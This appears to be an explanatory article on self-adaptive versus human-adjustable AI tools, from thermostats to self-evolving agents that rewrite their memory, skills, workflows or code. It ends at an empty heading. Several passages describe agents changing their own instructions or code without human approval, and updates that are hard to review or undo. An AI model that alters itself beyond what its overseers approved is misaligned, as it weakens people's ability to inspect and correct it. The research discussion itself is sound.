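# Self-adaptive and human-adjustable AI tools: autonomy and human control in deployed systems

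## What separates a tool that adapts itself from one that people adjust?

A self-adaptive AI tool changes its own later behaviour while people use it, without a person approving each change. It may update a statistical model, save notes from earlier sessions, store new skills or rearrange the steps it follows. A human-adjustable tool changes only when a person reconfigures it by editing a setting, a rule or written instructions. Researchers in human-computer interaction have studied both kinds since the 1980s, at first in features such as menus and mail filters. The distinction now matters for medical devices and for AI agents (systems that choose their own steps and use tools to carry out a task), because who controls the changes affects who can oversee a product, how regulators approve it and who is responsible when it does harm.

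A household thermostat can adapt itself or rely on a person to adjust it. On a programmable thermostat, a person enters times and temperatures, and the device follows them until the person edits them. Google's Nest thermostats can create the schedule themselves. According to Google's *How Nest thermostats learn*, older models start from the first day's adjustments and after about a week respond only to a pattern of at least two similar changes. Turning the heating down on a Monday and again the next day then changes the schedule for every weekday, while doing so on a Friday and Saturday changes it for all seven days. If the owner switches learning off, turning the ring holds the new temperature only until the next scheduled change, and repeating the adjustment doesn't change the schedule.

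Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)* lists three settings. With Automatic, the thermostat changes the schedule and then notifies the owner. With Suggestions, it proposes a change, which the owner accepts or rejects. With Off, it does not change the schedule.

### Who controls the change

*A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (Findlater and McGrenere, 2004) classifies interfaces by whether they change during use and, if so, who controls the change. It calls an interface that does not change "static"; for AI products the usual word is *locked*. If the system controls the change, the paper calls the interface "adaptive", which corresponds to *self-adaptive* here. If the user controls it, the paper's term is "adaptable" or "customizable", which corresponds to *human-adjustable*. When the system and the user share control, the design is *mixed-initiative*,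 as with a Nest thermostat set to Suggestions.

Nearly every self-adaptive product has an off switch, so a tool can be self-adaptive even though users have some control over it. Microsoft's Office 2000 hid rarely used menu items and brought an item back once the user had selected it. Users could turn this feature off or reset its data, but they could not view or edit the record of their habits that drove it. The menus were still self-adaptive because users controlled whether they adapted but not any particular adaptation.

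Users can sometimes predict a change they cannot control. Jameson (2007), in *Adaptive Interfaces and Agents*, illustrates this with Microsoft's adaptive menus. A user who clicks a previously unused item can predict with certainty that it will move to the main part of the menu, but cannot prevent this.

Between the poles lies a range. Oppermann, Rashev and Kinshuk, in *Adaptability and Adaptivity in Learning Systems*, build on definitions that Oppermann gave in 1994 and mark five positions:

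- the system changes itself and the user has no control;
- the system changes itself but informs the user beforehand;
- the system suggests changes and the user selects among them;
- the user asks for a change and the system carries it out;
- the user makes the change and the system initiates nothing.

The Nest thermostat falls in the middle of this list when set to Suggestions and at the bottom when set to Off. The Automatic setting fits less neatly because the owner does hear about changes, but only after the thermostat has made them.

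Oppermann and his co-authors think the right choice depends on the tool. They favour user control for office software, partly because a system that adapts has to monitor the person using it. They lean towards adaptation for teaching software, because students use a program for a short time and seldom customize it, and because a tutor has to judge what a student understands even where the student disagrees. Their argument is based on the nature of the task, not on an experiment, but it is a useful warning against assuming that user control is always best.

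### Acting alone and changing alone

*Autonomy of action*, how much a tool does without asking a person, is separate from *autonomy of change*, how far it can alter its own later behaviour without asking. The textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) reproduces a well-known ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the human makes every decision. At level 5 the computer performs a task if the human approves, at level 6 the human has a set time to veto, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the human. All ten levels describe autonomy of action, and a system at any of them could behave the same way next year or differently next week.

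The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which explain the definition in the EU's AI Act, also treat autonomy and adaptiveness as closely related but "different dimensions" of how a system functions. A system needs some autonomy to count as AI under the Act, but it doesn't have to be adaptive, meaning capable of self-learning that lets its behaviour change during use.

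| | Little autonomy of change | Much autonomy of change |
|---|---|---|
| **Little autonomy of action** | A spam filter that learned from labelled mail before release and now sorts by fixed patterns | A spam filter that keeps learning from its user's corrections, but still only sorts mail |
| **Much autonomy of action** | A locked diagnostic system that issues results with no clinician involved | An assistant agent that carries out tasks unprompted and revises its own instructions |

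The two spam filters may look identical when bought, but a year later one of them works differently in every household. The worst either can do is misplace a message. A single error by the diagnostic system can do far more damage, but the system repeats that error on the same input, so a tester has a fair chance of finding it before sale. The agent in the bottom right cell can make serious mistakes that never appeared in testing.

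### Five steps in any change

Labels such as "self-adaptive" compress several decisions into one word. An older scheme takes them apart. Hartmut Dieterich and colleagues reviewed more than 200 papers on adapting interfaces in the early 1990s and found four stages: initiative, proposal, decision and execution. López-Jaquero, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, in *Towards an Extended Model of User Interface Adaptation*, extended this to seven stages and asked of each whether the user, the system or a third party performs it. For AI tools that learn, five steps cover most of what matters:

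1. *Propose*: draft a specific change.
2. *Test*: check what the change does, ideally on cases that did not prompt it.
3. *Approve*: decide that the change may take effect.
4. *Put into effect*: write it into the model, memory, settings or code.
5. *Undo*: return the system to its earlier state.

Different parties can perform each step of a change. When the Nest thermostat is set to Suggestions, it proposes a change, the owner approves it, and the thermostat applies it. On Automatic, the owner approved the mode once, perhaps years ago, and nobody approves the individual changes. Older models require two similar adjustments before they change the schedule, which filters the evidence for a change but doesn't test the resulting schedule.

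*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to separate testing an update from approving it. In its model of an agent that updates itself, one mechanism turns experience into candidate updates, another selects among them or selects none, and a third commits the choice. Selection depends on a score for how useful the update looks and a condition for whether the agent has authority to make it. A high score is evidence that the update worked on some task, but it doesn't give the agent permission to apply the update everywhere.

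The tests used to approve updates can also be weak. In the experiments in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards on which updates an agent kept reduced harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2% but raised missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. Validation when an update was selected agreed with performance on unseen episodes only about 56% of the time, so a person or system that relies on such a check to approve updates has poor information.

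Undoing what a tool has learned can be difficult, even on a thermostat. Google's *Disable learning for the temperature schedule* explains that turning learning off stops future changes but leaves the learned schedule in place. Resetting permanently erases the learned preferences. Neither option provides *rollback*, which would restore an earlier schedule. With an agent, deleting a bad memory may not be enough, because the agent may have already built a skill or a rule from it. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on repairing skills and rules derived from bad memories.

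### Hard cases

If a provider's staff approve an update that makes an assistant answer differently overnight, people have adjusted the tool. To its users, the change may look like self-adaptation because they did not propose, test or approve it. Findlater and McGrenere mention that designers and administrators have traditionally adapted interfaces too, and López-Jaquero and colleagues give an available update as an example of a change that a third party starts. A system can thus stay fixed between updates and still give its users no say in how it changes. If the provider instead retrains the model automatically on usage data and releases the result without human review, no person approves each change, and the service as a whole adapts itself.

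A fixed model with a growing memory causes more confusion, because "the model does not learn from your conversations" can be true of a tool that changes every day. Chen and colleagues write the state of an agent at step $t$ as

$$A_t = (\Theta_t, M_t, T_t, W_t),$$

where $\Theta_t$ stands for the model's parameters, $M_t$ for memory and context, $T_t$ for tools and skills, and $W_t$ for workflow. An update to any of the four produces a new state $A_{t+1}$. The parameters can stay fixed throughout while the agent's behaviour drifts. What counts is whether the system itself writes something that lasts and that steers later behaviour. A program that only searches a fixed set of documents does not qualify, and neither does a correction that vanishes when the conversation ends.

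According to Anthropic, its programming agent Claude Code has two kinds of memory. The user writes instruction files, and Claude writes "auto memory" notes based on the user's corrections and preferences. Both load at the start of every conversation, and Claude treats them as context, not as enforced configuration. If the test is who controls the change, the instruction files make the product human-adjustable and the notes make it self-adaptive. It therefore seems better to classify each mechanism separately than to give the whole product one label.

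The last case is a user who tells an assistant to rewrite its own instructions. OpenClaw, an agent that can work with a person's messages, files and calendar, reads a file called SOUL.md that sets its tone and character. OpenClaw's documentation supplies a prompt that users can paste in to have the agent rewrite that file. The user asks for the change and the agent composes it, which matches the fourth position on Oppermann's range. López-Jaquero, Vanderdonckt and colleagues distinguish *delegation*, where the result comes back to the person who requested it, who makes the final decision, from *transfer*, where it does not come back. If the user reads the new file before it takes effect, the user has adjusted the tool with the agent's help. If the agent saves the file without that review, the user has requested a change but has not approved the agent's wording.

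OpenClaw's template for the same file goes further. It encourages the agent to update the file as it learns, with instructions to tell the user when it does. The user neither requests the change nor approves it beforehand, so this is self-adaptation with notice, much like the Nest on Automatic.

### Predictability against relief: the 1997 debate

At two conferences in 1997, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated whether people should want tools that adapt themselves. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debate.

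Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, his own term for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see results at once and can reverse what they did. He reasoned that people who can predict the results of their actions feel in control, and that people in control will take responsibility for the outcome. He pointed to cockpits and nuclear control rooms, where operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do switch it off, even in emergencies when it might have helped. He also disliked the phrase "intelligent, autonomous agents", because it encourages people to blame the computer for failures that programmers or operators caused.

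Maes argued for software that learns a person's interests and takes initiative, because networks change constantly, most users have no training, and the number of things to keep track of grows. Past some point, she argued, people have to delegate. She said a better interface wouldn't remove that need, because people don't want to do some jobs at all. She wouldn't repair her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing it. She accepted that people who delegate a job learn less about it. She limited her claim to tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as recommending a web page, because she thought it very hard to build an agent that is always right.

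Her examples combine the two kinds of autonomy, which the debate never quite separated, in different proportions. Letizia watched a person browse the web, learned their interests and pointed out pages, so it adapted a good deal but took very little action itself. Kasbah sold second-hand goods. The owner of a CD might set an asking price of $12, a floor of $9, a deadline of two months and a bargaining style, and the agent then haggled alone within those limits. Shneiderman's worry about responsibility has less force against either tool than against an agent that both haggles alone and revises its own floor price. Kasbah's user knew the worst price in advance and Letizia's could ignore a bad suggestion, but a user of the combined agent would have neither protection.

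By the end of the debate, Shneiderman and Maes agreed that users should understand an agent and be able to take back control from it. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation rather than replace it, and that people should take responsibility for the agents that act for them. She attributed much of the remaining disagreement to the fact that Shneiderman worked with professionals and well-organized data, while she worked with untrained users and the web. Hornbæk and colleagues trace mixed-initiative interfaces to this agreement and consider the debate still relevant.

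Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on adaptation. He accepted it "below the table", where algorithms set a car's engine speed or manage disk space, as long as users could still predict what the system would do. A modern assistant's memory often fails that condition, since a note saved last week can change today's answer. For adaptation that affects users in this way, Maes had already proposed letting them see the model the system has built of them. Shneiderman praised the idea but said he rarely saw it in practice.

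## How does a deployed AI system change its own behaviour?

A deployed AI system generally changes its own behaviour by acting, getting feedback and rewriting part of itself. It can store what it has learned in notes that it reads again in the next conversation, in the model's weights (the numbers that training sets, also called parameters), in a library of skills, in the workflow that fixes the order of steps, or in its own program code. Whether anyone can read or undo the change depends a good deal on where it is stored.

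### The update loop

Two surveys, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, and Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, write this process in nearly the same way, as a function that takes the old system and returns a new one:

$$\theta' = f(\theta, \tau, r)$$

- $\theta$ is the whole system before the update: model, memory, tools and workflow. (Machine-learning papers often use $\theta$ for the weights alone. Here it is wider, like the four-part state $A_t$ that Chen and colleagues use.)
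- $\tau$ is the trajectory, the record of what the system observed and did during a task.
- $r$ is the feedback, which may be a score, a written criticism or simply an outcome, such as a program that crashes.
- $f$ is the procedure that turns all this into a change.
- $\theta'$ is the system afterwards.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to add up a month's payments, and the payment service returns them twenty at a time. The assistant reads only the first twenty, so the total it reports is too low. In this example, $\tau$ is the list of requests the assistant made and $r$ is the user's complaint. The procedure $f$ may simply be a second call to the same model, prompting it for a note to save for next time. If the assistant saves "check for further pages before adding up", $\theta'$ differs from $\theta$ by one line of text.

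The formula hides a choice, because more than one lesson fits the complaint. The assistant might equally decide to make the user confirm every total. The three mechanisms that Chen and colleagues distinguish, described above, fit inside $f$. Slightly simplified, they are

$$\Delta_t = P(A_t, \tau_t, r_t), \qquad \delta_t^{\star} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \Delta_t, \hat u_t, c_t), \qquad A_{t+1} = U(A_t, \delta_t^{\star}).$$

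$P$ proposes the candidates $\Delta_t$, $\pi$ selects $\delta_t^{\star}$ using the usefulness score $\hat u_t$ and the authority condition $c_t$, and $U$ commits the selected update, or else revises, ignores or quarantines it. Asking the user to confirm every total might score well on $\hat u_t$ because it would have prevented the complaint, but still annoy the user. Passing $c_t$ shows only that the update meets the controls that exist at step $t$, which may leave out things the user cares about.

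Definitions differ on how much of this must happen without people. Lin and colleagues require that feedback steers the changes towards better performance, that the changes outlast the session, and that the agent decides when and what to change without approval at each step. This excludes an assistant that stores every conversation unfiltered, though such an assistant is still self-adaptive in the wider sense. Gao and colleagues use a looser definition that includes early-stage systems, because they regard evolution without human involvement as an aspiration and not yet the norm.

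Lin and colleagues also point out that $\theta$ can contain parts of $f$. In the payments example, the same model does the sum and writes the lesson, so changing the model would also change the lessons it writes. In the systems below, people still supply much of $f$, such as the test questions, the scoring or the rule for what is kept.

### Model weights

A model can train on its own output. Self-rewarding language models, for example, write several answers, rank them and train on the ranked pairs. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, object that methods of this kind can't get past the model's own ability to judge an answer. Their system, SEAL, published in June 2025, learns from outside text instead. To absorb a new passage, it works as follows:

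1. The model reads the passage and writes a "self-edit", which here is a list of things the passage implies.
2. A fine-tuning program trains the model on the passage and the list, adjusting a small set of added weights.
3. The changed model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The training process picks out the self-edit that helped most and trains the model to write more like it.

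Steps 1 and 2 make up the update. Steps 3 and 4 train the model to write better updates, which requires questions with known answers.

The test used passages from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Without the passage in view, the unmodified model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised accuracy only to 33.5%. Adding the model's own list, before it had practised writing such lists, raised it to 39.7%, and using lists written by the much larger GPT-4.1 raised it to 46.3%. After two rounds of practice, SEAL reached 47.0%. So nearly all of the gain came from rewriting the passage, and a small model could learn to rewrite passages about as well as a large one. When the model was trained on 200 passages in a single run, accuracy fell to 43.8%, which was still higher than the alternatives.

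Two problems keep this method from being ready for use in a product. When Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. Training the model to write self-edits is also slow, because evaluating each one requires fine-tuning and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. They chose SQuAD because the base model can understand its passages when they are in its context. For a single document, it would therefore be simpler to save the text and show it to the model again.

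*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, moves a little more of $f$ into the model by having it write its own templates. SEAL gave the model a human-written template, such as an instruction to list implications.

### Memory and written playbooks

Changing what the model reads takes fewer resources than changing its weights. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ACE, in which one model plays three roles. ACE keeps a playbook of short entries, each holding a strategy, a fact about the field or a common mistake, and the model receives this playbook with every task.

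1. As Generator, it attempts the task and marks which entries helped or misled it.
2. As Reflector, it goes over the attempt and draws lessons from what worked and what failed.
3. As Curator, it turns the lessons into a few new or corrected entries.
4. Ordinary code, with no model involved, merges these into the playbook and removes near-duplicates.

Each entry has an identifier and counters for how often the Generator found it helpful or harmful.

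Step 4 guards against a failure that Zhang and colleagues saw in an earlier design, where the model rewrote its entire memory after each task. At step 60 of one run, the memory held 18,282 tokens (word fragments) and the agent scored 66.7%. The next rewrite summarized the memory down to 122 tokens, and the agent's score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored with no memory at all. ACE changes entries one at a time, so a single bad rewrite can't wipe out the memory.

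The main test was AppWorld, in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email. Using DeepSeek-V3.1, a standard agent averaged 42.4% across AppWorld's four scores. ACE, which learned as it worked through the test tasks, averaged 56.1%, or 59.5% when it had first built a playbook from training tasks. It attempted each test task before learning from it, so it couldn't benefit from having seen the task before. It learned only from signals such as whether its code ran, without access to correct answers.

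ACE can reduce accuracy when such signals are missing. In labelling items in financial documents, again without correct answers, its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%, but on another financial task, which involved calculation, it rose from 67.5% to 78.5%.

The AppWorld gain has also not carried over well to newer models. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested ACE and four other methods on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, using 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks and no correct answers to learn from. Averaged over all models and methods, self-adaptation added 1.4 points when each benchmark had its own memory and less than one point when the benchmarks shared a memory. On AppWorld with a separate memory, ACE raised Opus 4.7's score from 41.2% to 47.5% and Gemini's from 41.8% to 43.2%, but lowered GPT-5.4's from 44.6% to 39.1%. Fifty tasks give a playbook little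 time to grow, which may explain part of the difference from the 2025 result.

Yan and colleagues conclude that weaker models don't benefit, because they fail too often to collect useful experience. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. GPT-5.4 counts as the weak model partly because it scored 2% on a set of expert academic questions where Gemini scored 52%. A gap that large looks more like a fault in the set-up than a difference in ability.

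Their result on mixed tasks seems more reliable, and it matters more for a general assistant. When they shuffled all six benchmarks into one stream, ACE's average effect went from a gain of 2.3 points to a loss of 1.3. A-Mem, which stores notes and fetches only those that match the current task, gained 2.2. ACE puts its lessons into the prompt, so advice about email apps stays there when the agent is repairing software.

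### Skills and tools

A skill is a reusable procedure for a kind of task. Some skills are written instructions, which work like any other text the model reads, and others are programs the agent can run. Lin and colleagues treat programs separately because a new program extends what the agent can do, while new instructions only affect how it reasons. Agents can create such programs in the middle of a job. For example, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a software problem.

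*PILOT in the Loop* (AllSpark Team, 2026) introduced PILOT in August 2026. PILOT stores both skills and memory, and runs two copies of one model: a worker that does the task, and a supervisor that receives the worker's questions and progress reports and can redirect or stop it. When the supervisor notices a procedure worth keeping or a recurring mistake, it writes a skill or a memory while the task is still running. Any worker that starts afterwards loads the updated skills and memory, even within the same task.

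PILOT ran repeatedly through all of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. During each sweep, it wrote candidate skills without knowing whether it had solved the task. After the sweep, the benchmark's checks determined which runs had succeeded, and only updates from those runs went into the shared library. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the supervisor proposed and the benchmark selected. The model's weights did not change. With GLM-5.1, the pass rate rose from 66.3% on the first sweep to 80.9% on the best later one. With Kimi-K2.6, it rose from 68.5% to 80.9%. The library grew from 62 to 83 skills with GLM-5.1 and from 50 to 81 with Kimi-K2.6.

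These gains are real, but PILOT attempted the same 89 tasks in every sweep, and 80.9% is the best result from many sweeps. PILOT could therefore reuse a skill it had learned while solving a task when it attempted that task again. The starting point also makes the gains look larger. In a separate experiment, PILOT attempted each task once with nothing stored, and passed 71.9% with GLM-5.1 and 71.3% with Kimi-K2.6. Measured from those scores, the gains shrink to 9.0 and 9.6 percentage points, although the two set-ups are not identical.

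A more informative comparison is with OpenCode and Pi, two other programs that let a model work as a coding agent. With GLM-5.1, the same initial skills and the same instruction to record what they learned, OpenCode improved by 7.9 points and Pi by 2.3. So the design of the software around the model affects how much an agent gains from experience. A deployed agent would not have a benchmark score for each run, so it would have to rely on its own judgement or on a user to say whether the job worked.

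### Workflows

Many AI products follow a workflow, for instance one in which a model drafts an answer, a second call criticizes it and a third revises it. Engineers usually design these by hand. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, automated the design. AFlow writes each workflow as a short program and searches for a good one by trial:

1. It picks an earlier workflow to build on.
2. A model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads what previous changes to that workflow did and makes one more, such as adding a review step or rewording an instruction.
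3. AFlow runs the new workflow five times on a set of practice problems with known answers.
4. It records the score, the change and whether the change helped, so that later rounds can use this.

The search stops after 20 rounds, or earlier if the best scores stop rising. The probability of picking workflow $i$ in step 1 is

$$P(i) = \lambda\,\frac{1}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{e^{\alpha(s_i - s_{\max})}}{\sum_{j} e^{\alpha(s_j - s_{\max})}},$$

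where $n$ is the number of workflows in the draw, $s_i$ is the score of workflow $i$ and $s_{\max}$ is the highest score. The constant $\alpha$, set to 0.4, controls how strongly a good score counts. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, a fifth of the probability is spread evenly whatever the scores. The blank starting workflow always stays in the draw, so the search can begin afresh if it has gone down a dead end.

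A system's changes to its own behaviour sometimes lower its accuracy. On a set of school mathematics problems, AFlow added a review step that altered finished answers without working through them again, and accuracy fell. In another round, it added an instruction to rephrase each problem, which led to too much focus on the word "discount".

In October 2024, AFlow's workflows, using GPT-4o-mini, averaged 80.3% on six benchmarks of question answering, coding and mathematics. Asking the model directly gave 72.8%, and the best hand-designed method, which collects five answers and takes the most common, gave 76.0%. The paper's headline improvement of 5.7% is relative to the hand-designed method's score, and equals 4.3 percentage points. AFlow chose its workflows on a fifth of the problems and was scored on the rest, so these results are better evidence of performance on new problems than PILOT's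 repeated sweeps. The gain over asking the model directly ranged from 12.3 points on a set of reading-comprehension questions to 0.8 on school mathematics, where the model already scored above 92%.

Whether AFlow counts as self-adaptive depends on how people use it. Someone has to collect problems with known answers and start the search for a workflow. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports a search that ran for the recommended 20 rounds, cost about $44 and produced a Python script. If a company installs that script and never runs the search again, the product has a locked workflow, even though a machine designed it. The product becomes self-adaptive only if the search runs again on data from use and installs its own results. *FlowScout* (2026) moves in that direction by using records of past tasks to guide its search.

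How well a tuned workflow performs also depends on the model that runs it. On one coding benchmark, GPT-4o-mini scored 94.7% with the workflow AFlow had found for it and 90.8% with the one found for DeepSeek-V2.5. If a provider swaps the model, a workflow may therefore perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

### The agent's own code

A coding agent is itself a program, so it can be asked to improve its own code. The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical system that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for an agent built on a language model. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, published in May 2025, tests its rewrites instead. (The team is not the one behind ACE, in spite of the surnames.)

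The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first holds a single simple one. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) reconstructs from the released logs how it makes new ones. It draws a parent from the archive with probability proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma\big(10(s-0.5)\big)}{1+c}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $s$ is the parent's score and $c$ is the number of children it already has. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, and a childless agent that solves 20% gets about 0.05. Once the better agent has nine children, its weight has also fallen to 0.05, and the two are about equally likely to be chosen. Weak agents thus get their turn, which matters because some changes pay off only several generations later. The ancestors of the best agent in the main run include two that scored lower than their own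 parents.

Next, the system usually picks a task that the parent failed. A separate model, o1, reads the log of the attempt, including the results of tests that the parent never saw, and proposes an improvement. It is instructed not to tailor the proposal to that one task. The parent then makes the change in its own code to produce a child. The system tests the child on 10 coding tasks, then on more if it does well. If the child still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

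After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a subset of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. In a second run, on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The model stayed frozen throughout. The changes the agents made to themselves included finer editing tools and a procedure for trying a problem several times and having a model pick the best attempt.

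The 50.0% score probably overstates the improvement somewhat, because it comes from the best of many agents, tested on the tasks that guided the search. But the agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used to evolve it. That is double the original agent's score. It also did better than the original when Zhang and colleagues replaced the underlying model with others.

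In a control experiment, the original agent made all the edits instead of the improved agents, and progress tapered off early. This suggests that the agents were getting better at improving themselves as well as at the tasks, and so that part of $f$ was improving along with $\theta$. The agents could not change the rest of $f$, including the archive and the rule for choosing parents.

Later systems in this line have changed how parents are chosen and what evidence an edit draws on. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), for instance, can show an agent its attempts at several tasks at once, or an attempt by an agent from another branch of the family tree. Scores have also risen, with *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) citing one successor at 56.7% and another at 78.3% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. These systems use different models, so the scores don't show how much of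 the rise comes from better self-editing. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, September 2026), a review of the field, found that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that no study has established reliably accelerating improvement.

### Reading a change and taking it back

| Where the change is stored | Can a person read it? | How fast does it take effect? | Can it be undone? |
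|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights (SEAL) | No, only the text the model trained on | After fine-tuning, within a minute for one small edit | Only by going back to saved weights |
| Memory and playbooks (ACE) | Yes, in plain language | On the next task | Yes, entry by entry |
| Skills and tools (PILOT) | Yes, though some skills may be code | When the next worker starts, even within a task | Yes, skill by skill |
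| Workflows (AFlow) | Yes, by a programmer | After a search of up to 20 rounds | Yes, by reinstalling the old script |
| The agent's own code (Darwin Gödel Machine) | Yes, by a programmer, with growing effort | After hours for one new version, about two weeks for a full run | Yes, from the archive |

A provider that has kept a copy of the old weights can undo a weight change by restoring that copy, and SEAL's small sets of added weights are easy to discard. Lin and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they call weight changes irreversible because nobody can roll them back precisely. But nobody can reliably remove one lesson and keep the others, since all of them are mixed into the same numbers. Removing a lesson from a playbook is simple, unless the agent has already based something else on it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ACE could delete single entries for privacy or legal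 reasons, or when an expert finds one to be wrong.

People may not review a change even when they can read it. Somebody could review a new ACE entry in seconds, but the system is already using it on the next task. AFlow and the Darwin Gödel Machine are slow enough to leave time for a review, but their changes take more skill to judge. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-editing could make the Darwin Gödel Machine's code too complicated for people to follow.

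### What has reached products

Most language models in use in 2026 have fixed weights. Chen and colleagues wrote in October that the parameters of deployed models do not change automatically with new interactions. They change when the provider releases a new version. Between releases, the material around the model changes instead. Wang (2026) writes in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?* that "An agent can get better at its job without a new model."

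Memory is the most established way for a deployed AI system to change its own behaviour, as with Claude Code's automatic notes and OpenClaw's editable character file, both described above. Agents that write their own skills are also available. Lin and colleagues examined two open-source frameworks that people can install. They class OpenClaw as an agent with self-evolution added on and Hermes as one built around self-evolution.

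AI systems that change their own workflows or code during use are still mostly research. AFlow's code is public, and a developer can run it before releasing a product. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran in isolated environments with time limits, and its developers did not use the resulting agents on real software.

SEAL-style weight updates are also still confined to the laboratory, partly because of forgetting and cost. Another reason is probably that a provider typically serves the same weights to many customers, so a lesson learned from one would change the answers all the others get. A note or skill, by contrast, can be kept just for the person whose work produced it.

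## What can people adjust in an AI tool, and do the controls work?

People can adjust anything from a single setting to the goal a tool pursues, although few products let ordinary users make the deeper changes. It is less certain how much control these adjustments give them. Many people don't use the controls, and when researchers tested the feedback buttons on YouTube and TikTok, some of the buttons had far less effect than a user would expect.

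### The layers a person can reach

From shallow to deep, the layers are roughly these:

- *Settings* offer a choice among options that the designer has prepared, such as Automatic, Suggestions and Off on a Nest thermostat.
- *Rules* make the tool treat certain cases in a fixed way. TikTok's keyword filters, for example, block videos that match words the user has listed.
- *Instructions in plain language* describe how a model should behave, as in the files that users write for Claude Code.
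- *Permissions* limit what the tool may read or do. TikTok asks new users for access to the phone's contact list, and they can refuse.
- *The order of steps* determines what happens when. In n8n, a program for building workflows, users link steps on a canvas, some of which call an AI model, and can move or remove any of them.
- *The objective* is what the tool tries to achieve. On Facebook and Instagram, users in the EU can replace a feed ranked by their predicted interests with a chronological one.

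Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, describe TikTok's filters, and met the contact-list request while creating test accounts.

How deeply a control changes a system has little to do with how much effort it takes to use. Switching to a chronological feed takes a few taps but replaces the feed's objective, while a long file of instructions may change only an assistant's tone. Users can also apply the same preference at different layers. A user who doesn't want an agent to delete files can write "never delete anything" in its instructions or remove its permission to delete. The instruction's effect depends on how the model interprets it, whereas removing the permission means other software blocks the attempt.

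Feedback buttons such as "Not interested" don't fit on the list, because pressing one gives a self-adaptive system more evidence rather than changing anything directly. The user can't see how much that evidence counts.

### Workflows and agents

The tool's design determines how many of these layers a person can use. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, published in December 2024, distinguishes workflows from agents, though companies often call both "agents". In a workflow, code written in advance sets the path, and models carry out some of the steps. An agent's model chooses the steps and tools as it goes.

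Anthropic recommends starting with the simplest design that works, which for many applications is a single call to a model with retrieved documents and examples. Workflows suit well-defined tasks that need consistent results. Agents suit open-ended tasks where nobody can predict the number of steps, but they cost more and their errors can compound. Workflows and agents differ in how autonomously they act, and either can be locked or self-adaptive.

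A workflow gives people definite places to make a change. Imagine a home insurer that processes 1,000 claims a week, using patterns that Anthropic describes:

1. A model reads each claim and fills in a form with the policy number, date, cause and amount.
2. Ordinary code checks the form and returns the claim to the customer if a field is empty or the policy doesn't exist. Anthropic calls a check of this kind a "gate".
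3. A model sorts the claim into theft, fire or water damage.
4. A model with separate instructions for each category checks the documents and recommends paying or refusing.
5. Code pays the claims recommended for payment up to €500 and sends everything else to a human claims handler.

Now a manager raises the limit in step 5 to €1,000. Suppose the model recommends paying 150 claims a week that fall between the old and new limits, so these no longer reach a handler. If 2% of the recommendations are wrong, the insurer pays about three bad claims a week, worth up to €3,000 in total, that a handler might have caught. The manager can estimate this beforehand by running last month's claims through the new version, and can reverse the change by re-entering the old limit.

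Adding a "storm damage" category to step 3 also changes only one step, but it has wider effects. Claims for rain that came through a broken roof used to go to the water-damage instructions, which require a plumber's report. They now go to instructions that require a weather record, which is an improvement. But the model may also file a pipe that burst on a stormy night under storms, and the customer then gets a request for the wrong document in step 4. Anthropic recommends separate routes because, without them, tuning a prompt for one kind of input can hurt performance on the others. That benefit depends on accurate sorting, so the manager should test the new category on old claims of every kind, including kinds it should not affect.

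If the insurer used an agent instead, the manager could write "send claims above €500 to a handler" in the agent's instructions, and could change the number just as easily as in the workflow. But the agent's model might not apply the limit correctly to every claim, whereas the workflow's code always does. To guarantee the limit, the insurer would have to cap the payments that the agent's tools can make.

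### Do people use the controls?

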